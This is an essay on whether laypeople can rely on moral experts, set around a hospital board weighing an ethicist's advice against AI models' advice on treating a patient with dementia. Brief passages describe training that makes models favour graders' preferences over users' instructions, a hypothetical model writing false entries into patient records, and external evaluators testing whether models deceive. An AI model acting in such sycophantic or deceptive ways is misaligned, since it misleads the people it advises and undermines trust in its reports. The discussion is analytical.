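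Some philosophers think society should rely on moral experts much as it relies on experts in empirical fields. One of them, Eric Vogelstein, wrote *Credentials for Moral Expertise* for the 2018 collection. A credential can support that reliance only if it identifies people who are better than others at judging moral questions as well as at arguing about them.

### Whether philosophical training improves moral judgment

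One reply to Hoffmann is that understanding and judgment are hard to separate. If philosophers understand a moral problem better than other people do, they should also judge it better, other things being equal. A board member might confuse refusing treatment with asking to be killed, or overlook that the patient could have revoked the statement at any time before the dementia set in. An ethicist who notices such mistakes will avoid some wrong answers. The advantage probably depends on the circumstances, and should be greater for a philosopher with a month to think about a question in their specialty than for one who has to answer on a ward at midnight. The advantage also shrinks once both sides have corrected their mistakes and still disagree about whether the earlier wishes or the present ones matter more.

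Lohmar offers a more ambitious argument. He has already argued that we should trust our own future selves on a moral question once they have prepared to answer it. Now he imagines an average person who wonders how much she ought to give to charity. To make sure that any improvement comes from moral thinking and not from better factual information, he supposes that she already knows as much about the charities as moral philosophers do. He then gives her what philosophers have, one thing at a time:

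- She can spend some of the best hours of her week on the question, instead of thinking about it in the margins of her daily life.
- When new ideas start to run out, she gains access to what others have written and the skill to assess it. She reads Peter Singer's comparison between ignoring distant poverty and walking past a child drowning in a pond, as well as various criticisms of it.
- She presents her own view to people who have had the same advantages, and revises it until it survives their objections.

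Lohmar thinks we should expect her to answer moral questions more accurately than she did at the start. If so, we should expect the same of moral philosophers, because they have the same advantages.

This is a clever way around the missing start of the chain, because the board doesn't have to check any philosopher's verdicts. It already trusts preparation in its own case, and it can find out how much preparation someone else has done. Lohmar also considers the objection that philosophers may be biased. He replies that the bias would have to be peculiar to philosophers and strong enough to cancel all their advantages, which he finds unlikely. He considers confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, the most plausible candidate, but he thinks debate with other philosophers counteracts it.

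But people who go through the whole process reach different views. Lohmar's own reading list on charity includes Singer's demanding view and a paper arguing that giving is less morally demanding than people usually think. If moral philosophers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, exactly half of them are wrong, so picking one at random is no better than tossing a coin. If they split 60 to 40, a philosopher picked at random has a 60 percent chance of being right if the majority is right, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Philosophers can therefore be more reliable than other people on moral questions overall but no help on the ones that divide them. Lohmar's argument gives the board a good reason to prefer the ethicist's opinion to a random visitor's, but a much weaker reason to accept it on a question about which other ethicists disagree.

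Experiments offer another way to test philosophers' judgment. Psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence ordinary people's moral intuitions. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses the reply that philosophical training makes professionals' intuitions more reliable. Those who give this reply often compare philosophers with physicists, whose judgments we don't doubt just because untrained people get physics wrong.

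The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in studies published in 2012 and 2015. They gave short moral cases to professional philosophers and to other people, and varied the order. In some cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person or pushes one person into its path. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterward. In the later study, philosophers' answers also depended on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Asking participants to stop and reflect did not reduce these effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

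Some of these verdicts must have been mistaken, because the order of two stories doesn't affect whether it is permissible to push someone in front of a trolley. The results are strong evidence against trusting a philosopher's quick reaction to a case, but weaker evidence against Lohmar, whose imaginary philosopher reads the literature and faces months of criticism before settling on a view. Ethicists in hospitals often have to answer within a day or two, so the board should ask whether the recommendation comes from long study of similar cases or from the ethicist's first impression.

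### When a second opinion adds evidence

The board could also ask more people. If nine out of ten ethicists said that the hospital should honor the refusal, that would seem to be a good reason to honor it. Goldman raises a doubt about such counts with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers. Similarly, a rumor does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

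Goldman makes the point precise with Bayesian reasoning, a method of updating one's confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. Let $H$ be the claim in dispute, and let $X$ be the fact that the first expert believes it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much likelier the expert is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the expert's opinion is no evidence either way. Now let $Y$ be the fact that a second expert believes the claim too. By the rules of probability, the ratio for both opinions together is the first ratio multiplied by another:

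$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The second fraction compares how likely the second expert is to agree with the first when the claim is true and when it is false. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the follower's opinion adds nothing. A less devoted follower who agrees 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also adds nothing. The second opinion adds support for the claim only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

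Hoffmann applies this to ethics with an example. Suppose the board starts with a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.5 that the hospital should honor the refusal. Three ethicists then say, one after another, that it should. If they are independent and each has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that they answer questions like this correctly 60 percent of the time, each opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. The table shows the board's credence after each opinion, and what happens if the ethicists do worse than chance or if the second and third copy the first.

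| Ethicists in agreement | Reliability 0.6, independent | Reliability 0.4, independent | Reliability 0.6, the later ones copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Real cases usually fall between full independence and copying. If the second ethicist would agree with the first 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 80 percent of the time when the first is wrong, their agreement raises the board's credence from 0.60 to only about 0.63.

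Goldman describes two ways a second expert can satisfy the condition. The expert might reach the conclusion by an entirely separate route, like another eyewitness or a scientist who runs a different experiment. Or the expert might start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first one never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. In both cases the second expert might well have noticed if the first had made a mistake.

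For this reason Goldman does not think a novice should automatically side with the majority. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to believe them, because he thinks creationists rely more on the opinion leaders of their movement. He allows that a novice may be able to decide by numbers when almost all the other experts agree with one side. But the numbers are usually closer, and then a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can provide stronger evidence than a larger one.

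### Followers who choose their expert well

David Coady defended counting heads against Goldman in 2006. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady objects that Goldman assumes the probabilities stay fixed while the novice learns who agrees with whom. But a novice is usually unsure how good the first expert is, and other people's trust can be evidence about that. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe it on the forecaster's word alone. If they are good at judging forecasters, their agreement should make the novice more confident that the day will be cold, even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves.

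A calculation shows that Coady is right about such cases. Suppose I think the forecaster is equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or to be guessing. If my credence in a cold day starts at 0.5, a forecast of cold raises it to 0.65. Then I learn that a neighbor trusts this forecaster, and I know that the neighbor trusts good forecasters 80 percent of the time and guessers only 20 percent of the time. I should now be 80 percent confident that the forecaster is good, which raises my credence in a cold day to 0.74, even though the neighbor has never looked at a weather map.

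Goldman's formula, however, gives the same result. If the day turns out cold, the forecaster who predicted it is more likely to be a good one, and so more likely to have the neighbor's trust. The neighbor is therefore more likely to agree with the forecast when it is true than when it is false, as Goldman requires. Coady's followers differ from the guru's because they would not have followed just anyone. His example shows that deferential people can add evidence, but it does not refute Goldman's condition.

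A large following is also less useful as evidence in ethics than in meteorology. The neighbor can learn to pick good forecasters by comparing forecasts with the weather. If a hundred hospitals follow the same famous ethicist, their choice is evidence about the ethicist only if hospitals are good at choosing ethicists, and they have the same difficulty recognizing a good one as the board does. They may have chosen the ethicist because other hospitals did.

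### Reliability and independence in ethics

Hoffmann argues that we can't assume either reliability or independence in ethics, so a novice can't rely on agreement among ethicists. The two assumptions need separate treatment, because a novice can do much more to investigate independence than reliability.

If the board thinks it equally likely that ethicists are right 60 percent or 40 percent of the time on questions like this one, agreement among them doesn't help it. Three ethicists, or three hundred, who all say that the hospital should honor the refusal could be unusually perceptive or could share the same blind spot, so the board's credence should stay at 0.5. If the board is 75 percent confident that the higher figure is correct, three independent, agreeing opinions raise its credence to about 0.64, well short of the 0.77 in the table.

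Lohmar would say that Hoffmann's doubt about reliability is too pessimistic, because ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions and philosophers do better than ordinary people. This seems right for moral questions in general. But many of these questions are easy, such as whether one may torture animals for fun, and someone can do well on average while doing poorly on the hard ones. Hoffmann's doubt is therefore too strong as a claim about all of ethics, but reasonable about the disputed questions on which people seek advice.

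Independence is a matter of degree, and there is some reason to expect it among philosophers. Goldman thinks that a novice may presume partial independence among scientists who criticize one another's work. Philosophers criticize one another constantly, and a young philosopher can make a reputation by refuting a famous one. But Goldman also points out that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties, even if they don't influence each other directly. Many ethicists grew up in similar societies and read the same books in graduate school.

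In the extreme case, shared influences would keep any agreement among experts from adding evidence. Goldman notes that this would happen in science if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflected nature. A skeptic could make a similar argument about upbringing. If two ethicists favor honoring refusals only because both grew up among people who prize independence, and would have favored it whether or not it was right, then the second ethicist's agreement adds no evidence to the first's.

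Barnett shows in *Belief Dependence* that people can also fail to be independent without having met. He imagines two methods for telling a chicken's sex, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut. Each is right 90 percent of the time. Dawn uses the first method and judges a certain chicken female, while millions of other people use the second and judge it male. If nobody misapplies either method, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because knowing one strut user's conclusion is enough to predict all the others. On Barnett's view, if we could have been sure beforehand that a group would all agree, we should give their agreement no more weight than a single member's opinion.

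People who share a moral theory, like people who share a method for sexing chickens, can agree because they use the same method. If a hundred utilitarians calculate that giving the antibiotics would produce the most well-being, they have mainly shown what utilitarianism implies about the case, and a few competent calculations would probably have shown that. The board would learn more if a utilitarian, a Kantian and a Catholic theologian reached the same conclusion from different starting points. It can find out which tradition an ethicist belongs to, who taught them and whether they saw a colleague's recommendation before writing their own. A novice can check these things without judging the moral question, so agreement among ethicists may carry some weight if they reached it independently.

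*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey in which most of the 4,087 respondents believed that philosophical training and experience contribute to moral expertise. Their agreement should not be treated as thousands of separate confirmations, because people who have spent years on such training might well believe this whether or not it is true. The answers also varied with personal and professional characteristics, including age and whether the respondent worked in moral philosophy.

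Experts can also lose some of their independence by listening to one another, which can make reputation a worse guide to who is good. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rate each other but form their beliefs from their own tosses. In the other, they also adjust their beliefs toward those of the scientists with the best records. The second community settled too early on the opinions of a few people. It ended up with less accurate beliefs, and a scientist's influence was a poorer guide to their accuracy.

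The scientists in Huang's simplified model could check every prediction against the next toss, which ethicists can't do with a moral verdict. The result doesn't show that prominent ethicists are worse than obscure ones. But if a community can elevate the wrong people even when everyone sees their full records, the board should be cautious about relying on an ethicist's fame, because ethics has no such records.

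### Agreement among AI models

Suppose the board puts the case to three more AI models, and all of them recommend treatment, as the first one did. The four recommendations are weaker evidence against the ethicist's view than four independent opinions would be, because developers train many models on much of the same text, including the same books and articles about medical ethics. They also use similar methods to shape the models' answers, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. Two models can therefore make the same mistake without either having seen the other's answer, as can two people who use the same method for sexing chickens. Asking one model the same question a hundred times is an even weaker way to collect opinions, though it shows how stable the model's answer is.

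How much a second model adds depends on how often it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 82 percent of questions, and someone who initially thought yes and no equally likely could be almost 99 percent confident in an answer they shared. Suppose instead that they agree on 97 percent of questions. Then when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 85 percent of the time. If mistakes are equally common whether the right answer is yes or no, the second model's agreement raises that person's confidence from 90 percent to only about 91 percent.

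The board could easily measure how often the models agree, but that wouldn't show whether they share the same errors. Two independent models that were each right 98.5 percent of the time would also agree on about 97 percent of questions. To tell independent accuracy from shared error, somebody has to know the right answers to a good number of the questions. The board could run this check on medical facts, and if two models made the same factual mistakes, they would be suspect on moral questions too. But it couldn't directly distinguish shared insight from shared error on disputed moral questions.

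Agreement between a model and a human adviser raises similar problems. If the first model had sided with the ethicist, the board would have had to ask whether the model was repeating a view common among the ethicists whose work was in its training data, and whether the ethicist had consulted the model before making a recommendation. The ethicist has talked to the patient's family and the nurses, but the models have only the board's description of the case. If that description leaves out something important, all four models will miss it.

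## Looking at an adviser's interests and conduct

Advisers can also agree because the same people pay them. A novice can often find out who pays an adviser more easily than what the adviser has read, and Goldman counts facts about an expert's interests among the more accessible kinds of evidence. Goldman thinks a novice may justifiably trust one of two experts more if the novice has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. An expert can be biased without lying. For example, an expert witness whom defense lawyers hire repeatedly has a reputation with them to protect, and may sincerely come to see each new case their way.

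Goldman's example is a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were all correct, at least 33 of every 100 company-sponsored studies were wrongly favorable, which is more than a third of the 95 favorable ones. But the companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, in which case the distortion was smaller than these figures suggest.

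A researcher can make this comparison without knowing which drugs work, so a similar one could be tried with ethicists. Suppose ethicists employed by hospitals recommended ending expensive treatment in 38 percent of a set of cases, and ethicists employed by patients' groups did so in 5 percent of the same cases. Something other than the merits of the cases would probably be affecting the recommendations of at least one group, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

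### When an influence is a distortion

Hoffmann thinks that evidence of bias is much less useful in ethics, because identifying a bias there requires a moral view. Everyone agrees that a company's profits have no bearing on whether its drug shrinks tumors, but it is much less clear that a person's own interests, or their family's, have no bearing on what that person ought to do. To call the influence of these interests a distortion, a novice must already have an opinion about how far people may favor themselves and those close to them, which is one of the things moral advisers disagree about.

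Philosophers disagree about whether favoring oneself is a mistake. R. M. Hare held that moral thinking gives equal weight to the equal interests of everyone affected, so someone who favors themselves is making a moral mistake. Kai Nielsen argued that reason alone does not require anyone to adopt the moral point of view, so a thoroughly selfish person may not be reasoning badly. Henry Sidgwick considered egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own greatest happiness, a serious method of ethics that he could not refute.

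But suppose a nephew who stands to inherit from the patient pays the ethicist $10,000 to recommend honoring the refusal. An egoist might approve of taking the money, but should still agree with Hare that the recommendation is now worthless as evidence. The ethicist would have made it whether or not it was right, so the ratio in Goldman's formula is 1. Hoffmann's argument is convincing only about whether a person may pursue an interest, which is a separate question from whether someone pursuing it will give accurate advice.

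The board can look for such influences by imagining them reversed. If a niece had paid for the opposite advice, the ethicist would have given it, though nothing about the patient would have changed. The test assumes that the hospital's duties to the patient don't depend on who paid the ethicist, which nobody in the dispute denies. The board can apply the same test to an ethicist who wants to please the senior doctor on the case, or who fears that the hospital will replace its ethicists with the AI model.

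Hoffmann's argument is much stronger when the influence on an adviser might itself be a moral reason or a source of insight. Suppose the ethicist's mother lived with dementia for six miserable years, and the ethicist would favor treatment if those years had been happy. The experience clearly affects the advice, but it may also have taught the ethicist something about what such patients go through. Or suppose a daughter can't bear to let her father die. Hare would want her to correct for her partiality, while others would think less of a daughter who felt none. The board can't call either influence a bias without taking a side. It can still use evidence of bias to rule out some bad advisers, but many sincere moral disagreements depend on loyalties and experiences like these.

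Goldman worries more about biases that run through a whole field, because a novice can't detect them by comparing its members. He mentions feminist epistemologists' concern that a profession may exclude certain viewpoints and so overlook evidence, and the possibility that researchers exaggerate results to attract funding. Clinical ethicists all have some interest in persuading hospitals that hard cases call for a clinical ethicist. People with advanced dementia don't write articles about advance refusals, so the literature the ethicist studied may give their point of view too little weight.

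Gauckler (2022), in *Expert identification for ethics expertise informed by feminist epistemology*, suggests looking for ethicists who are aware of their own biases and gaps in experience and tell people about them. Gauckler would combine this with evidence of education in moral philosophy and experience with the topic. The aim is modest, since such an ethicist only helps laypeople think the matter through, and the laypeople still reach a conclusion largely for their own reasons. If an ethicist admits to never having cared for someone with dementia, the board can talk to a person who has. But an adviser can learn to admit only harmless biases, and Gauckler concedes that there is no real way to avoid deliberate manipulation.

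### Whether a moral expert has to behave well

Laypeople expect moral experts to be good people, and Cholbi's account of moral expertise partly supports this expectation. On the traditional account, a moral expert reliably gives correct advice and can justify it adequately. Cholbi argues that a moral expert must also feel motivated to act on their own moral judgments, because someone could meet both traditional conditions and be completely indifferent to those judgments.

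But people act on bad moral judgments too. A man who believes that he must shun his divorced daughter may do so for decades, though he suffers greatly for it. His conduct shows that he is sincere, but he would be a terrible person to ask about families.

An adviser who ignores their own advice could still be what Driver calls a judge, and give excellent advice. A doctor who smokes can be right that patients should quit. Some philosophers reply that morality is different, because the reasons for giving moral advice are usually also reasons for following it. If the suffering of poor people moves an ethicist to tell others to donate, it should move the ethicist to donate too. On this view, someone who regularly ignores their own moral advice is either irrational or giving it from some other motive, and should not be trusted in either case.

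This reply is too quick to infer untrustworthy advice from untrustworthy conduct. Giving away money is harder than recommending it, so an ethicist who only recommends it may be weak-willed but correct. The board should worry more if the ethicist doesn't believe the advice. It should also worry if the ethicist urges hospitals to honor refusals but overrode their own father's refusal after he developed dementia. The ethicist may have panicked, or seeing him content may have changed the ethicist's mind about what such patients are owed. In the second case, the board has two conflicting verdicts from the same adviser, one of them formed while caring about a patient the ethicist knew very well. The board can notice this conflict just by comparing what the ethicist says with what the ethicist did.

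### How ethicists behave

If studying ethics improved both moral judgment and moral conduct, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tried to find out whether they do. *The Behavior of Ethicists* explains that this is difficult because ethicists are too scattered to bring into a laboratory, people tend to flatter themselves in surveys, and professors may behave differently at conferences than at home.

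Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about membership in academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, vegetarianism, organ and blood donation, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and honesty in filling out surveys. For some of these, they could also compare the answers with the professors' actual behavior.

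In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) summarize their studies as showing that ethicists behave no better, on average, than other professors, although the ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views. In one study, ethicists were no more or less likely than the others to act in line with the attitudes they expressed. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, with the exception of vegetarianism.

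To check how often professors answer student emails, the researchers wrote to them posing as students and counted the replies. BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62 percent of the messages and non-philosophers 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Professors who had claimed to answer at least 98 percent of their students' emails answered about 64 percent of the researchers' emails. The board would therefore learn little by asking the ethicist to rate their own conduct.

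These studies count strongly against using a job in ethics as a sign of good character, but they are much weaker evidence about ethicists' judgment. The ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues, but that doesn't show whether their stricter views are correct. They may see more clearly than their colleagues what morality requires, or their training may have made their judgment worse on those issues. The results are also averages, and they mostly concern everyday conduct, which is very different from deciding whether to treat a patient with dementia.

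### Interests behind an AI model

An AI model's developer wants hospitals to buy it. The developer may also prefer answers that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits, and recommending that a patient be treated might look safer to the developer than recommending that the patient be allowed to die. The board should ask about these interests as it would ask who sponsored a drug study.

Training can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that a grader scores highly. If graders give higher scores to answers they find agreeable, the model may learn to be agreeable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as this training goes on, models can increasingly favor graders' preferences over users' instructions. The board is a user, not a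 grader, but a model rewarded for pleasing graders could easily end up trying to please the board too.

With the model, the board can carry out the reversal that it could only imagine with the ethicist, who would remember being asked the first time. It can describe the case in two separate conversations, saying in one that it leans toward treatment and in the other that it leans toward honoring the refusal. If the recommendation changes to match, it mostly reflects the board's own opinion.

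A model can also behave in a way that resembles hypocrisy. It might recommend honesty with patients but make false entries when the hospital lets it update their records. That would be a good reason not to give it access to the records, but, as with the ethicist, it would not show that the advice was wrong.

### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as a company that sponsors a study of its own drug. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators investigate matters such as whether models deceive people and how far AI is speeding up AI research. They do not certify moral expertise, but the terms they work under show how an evaluator can be independent in some respects and dependent in others.

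In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve first. METR got better terms from Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

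According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the company defined in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI's terms in November were more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The nonprofit takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, may request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's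 agreements with its four assessors but argues that they fall short of its chief executive's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

An adviser's social ties matter as well as their financial interests. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

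These are good reasons for caution, but METR's conclusions have not always favored its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader can give such a finding extra weight for the same reason that an unfavorable drug study is more convincing when the drug's maker paid for it.

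Outsiders still can't examine all the evidence. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, the company refused to provide the full version. In a letter on the company's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

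A hospital could ask who pays the people who test a model's moral advice, who selects them, and who can cut their reports. It could understand the answers without knowing any ethics. But testers with no reason to favor the developer could still be wrong about which moral advice is good.

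## Judging an adviser by the arguments it gives

The board has so far looked at facts about its two advisers, such as their training and who pays them. It could also ask each of them for an argument. Suppose the ethicist sets one out in steps:

1. While still able to decide, the patient signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment in severe dementia, and never withdrew it.
2. People's decisions about their own future care still bind a hospital after they lose the ability to decide.
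3. Antibiotics for pneumonia are life-prolonging treatment.
4. So the hospital should honor the refusal.

The model's argument is that when patients can't decide for themselves, a hospital should do what is best for them as they are now. This patient enjoys most days and would probably have many more good days with antibiotics.

Goldman describes two ways a novice can learn from arguments like these. In *direct argumentative justification*, the novice comes to see that the premises are true and strongly support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for that reason. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the novice infers from how well the adviser argues that this adviser has more expertise than the rival, and concludes that the adviser is probably right.

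Goldman thinks novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, largely for the reasons that led Hardwig to call trust in experts blind. Novices often see only a newspaper's summary of an argument that appeared in full in a journal. Even when they have the full argument, the rival expert will dispute premises that novices can't check.

The indirect way demands less of the board. If the ethicist has a reply to every consideration the model offers, and the model has none to the ethicist's, the ethicist has what Goldman calls *dialectical superiority*. The board may be unable to tell whether any of the replies is good, but the best explanation may be that the ethicist knows more about the subject. Goldman regards this evidence as inconclusive, and gives even less weight to quick and smooth answers. An expert who has already thought about the objections will answer quickly, but so will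 a skilled debater or a witness coached by lawyers. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the courts.

### The astrologer's replies

Hoffmann dismisses this kind of evidence because a skilled astrologer also argues well. An astrologer whose prediction fails can blame an inaccurate time of birth or the influence of another planet, and a critic who knows little astrology may run out of objections before the astrologer runs out of replies. A listener could reasonably conclude that the astrologer knows a lot about astrology, but should not expect accurate horoscopes.

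This doesn't refute Goldman, who never claimed that winning an argument proves expertise. Winning is evidence as long as reliable advisers win more often than unreliable ones. Researchers could test this in meteorology by having forecasters debate each other and checking whether the more accurate ones win, but there is no independent way to check who is right about disputed moral questions. Hoffmann is therefore right that in ethics we lack a reason to think that people who argue better also judge better, so arguing well is good evidence only of ethics expertise.

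Even on generous assumptions, winning an argument would be fairly weak evidence. Suppose one adviser answers hard yes-or-no moral questions correctly 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the better adviser wins 70 percent of their arguments, whichever side is right. When the two disagree, the better adviser is right about 73 percent of the time. The board sees one of them win without knowing which is better, so the probability that the winner is right is

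$$0.70 \times 0.73 + 0.30 \times 0.27 \approx 0.59$$

The board would have gone from 50 percent confidence to 59 percent.

With an AI model the evidence may be weaker still, because a language model can quickly produce a polished reply to almost any objection on either side of a question. The board can test for this by asking the model, in a new conversation, to defend honoring the refusal. If it does so just as well, its success against the ethicist is evidence only of its skill at arguing. A bad performance is more informative than a good one, because an adviser who can't answer an obvious objection probably hasn't thought about the question enough, whatever the right answer is.

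### Whether moral arguments are easier to check

Ethics may be better suited to the direct way than the fields Goldman had in mind. An astronomer's premises can depend on measurements that a novice cannot take. The ethicist's second premise contains no technical terms, and any member of the board can look for cases where it fails.

One member might ask the model about a person who once signed a refusal of all pain relief and now, with severe dementia, is screaming from the pain of a broken hip. Hardly anyone would say the staff must leave the pain untreated, so the premise is too strong as it stands. Another member might ask about an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions the week before. If a hospital should simply do what is medically best for patients as they now are, the staff could give the blood, which few people working in a hospital would accept.

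Both advisers can revise their premises. The ethicist's premise can become that an earlier refusal binds the hospital unless following it would make the patient suffer badly. The model's can become that a patient's present good comes first only if the patient still has wishes and pleasures that conflict with the earlier decision. Both arguments then imply that the staff should relieve the pain and withhold the blood, but the advisers still disagree about the patient with pneumonia.

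Without any training, the board has found faults in both arguments and identified the claim the dispute depends on. It understands both revised premises but can't tell which one is true. Much of a moral argument is an exception to Goldman's pessimism, but the most important premise often isn't.

Another obstacle Hardwig described, the novice's ignorance of objections and replies, may be even worse in ethics. A novice reading a physics paper knows they are missing something, but a moral argument in plain English can seem complete, and a board member who finds it convincing may never suspect that it has a well-known objection.

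### Following an argument and trusting its author

If the board sees for itself that every premise of an argument is true and that the conclusion follows, it is hard to call this deference. The board believes the conclusion because of the premises, and would have the same reason to believe it if the argument had come in an unsigned letter. On Cholbi's distinction, the board has consulted the adviser without trusting the adviser's word.

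Direct justification, when it works, lets the board do without a moral expert but doesn't help it find one. An adviser with terrible judgment might happen to offer one excellent argument, and the board would be right to accept it.

Judging an adviser by its arguments can be useful even to people who could not have thought of those arguments, because checking something is often easier than finding it. A person who has given up on a crossword can see at once that a friend's completed grid fits the clues. Similarly, a board that would never have thought of the patient refusing pain relief can see why the example matters. An adviser can therefore be a very useful source of arguments for people who have no idea whether it is reliable.

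In practice, some trust usually remains. If the board learned that the nephew had bribed the ethicist after all, the premises would be just as true, but the board would have good reason to worry that the ethicist had left out objections. To the extent that the bribe should lower the board's confidence, the board was relying on the ethicist to present the argument fairly. It could rely on the ethicist less by inviting somebody with the opposite motive to look for omissions.

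### How readers rate a machine's moral reasoning

Judging an adviser by its arguments assumes that laypeople can tell a good moral argument from one that merely reads well. Several experiments have compared how people rate moral reasoning by humans and by language models.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed ten pairs of short passages to 286 adults chosen to resemble the US population. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The other was one of the answers the researchers had picked as the best from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

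Participants didn't yet know that a machine was involved, and only seven of them guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not as more compassionate. On a scale where −10 meant choosing the machine every time and +10 the student every time, the median score for overall quality was −1.4, a modest lean toward the machine. The effect size was large ($r = -0.64$), but it mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned the same way. When Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified the machine's passage more than half the time.

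The ratings may have had little to do with moral judgment. In the robbery example, both authors call the act wrong, so readers could only prefer one explanation to the other. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

Undergraduates are also a weak standard of comparison. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 letters from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style and had it answer the 20 letters, all published after GPT-4's release.

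Their pilot study recruited 187 people, including 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The two sources scored about equally well ($d = 0.08$, 95 percent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Other participants saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57 percent of the time. Laypeople recruited online chose it most often, almost 60 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

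The main experiment, with 642 laypeople, varied what participants knew. Those who had to choose a kind of adviser before seeing any advice chose the AI in 27 percent of dilemmas. Those who read both replies chose the AI in 47 percent when the authors' names were attached and 54 percent when the names were hidden. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise from 27 to 47 percent may come from a change in the question, because participants choosing in advance were asked whom they would rather hear from, while those who had read the replies were asked which advice was more useful. This change doesn't affect the comparison between attached and hidden names.

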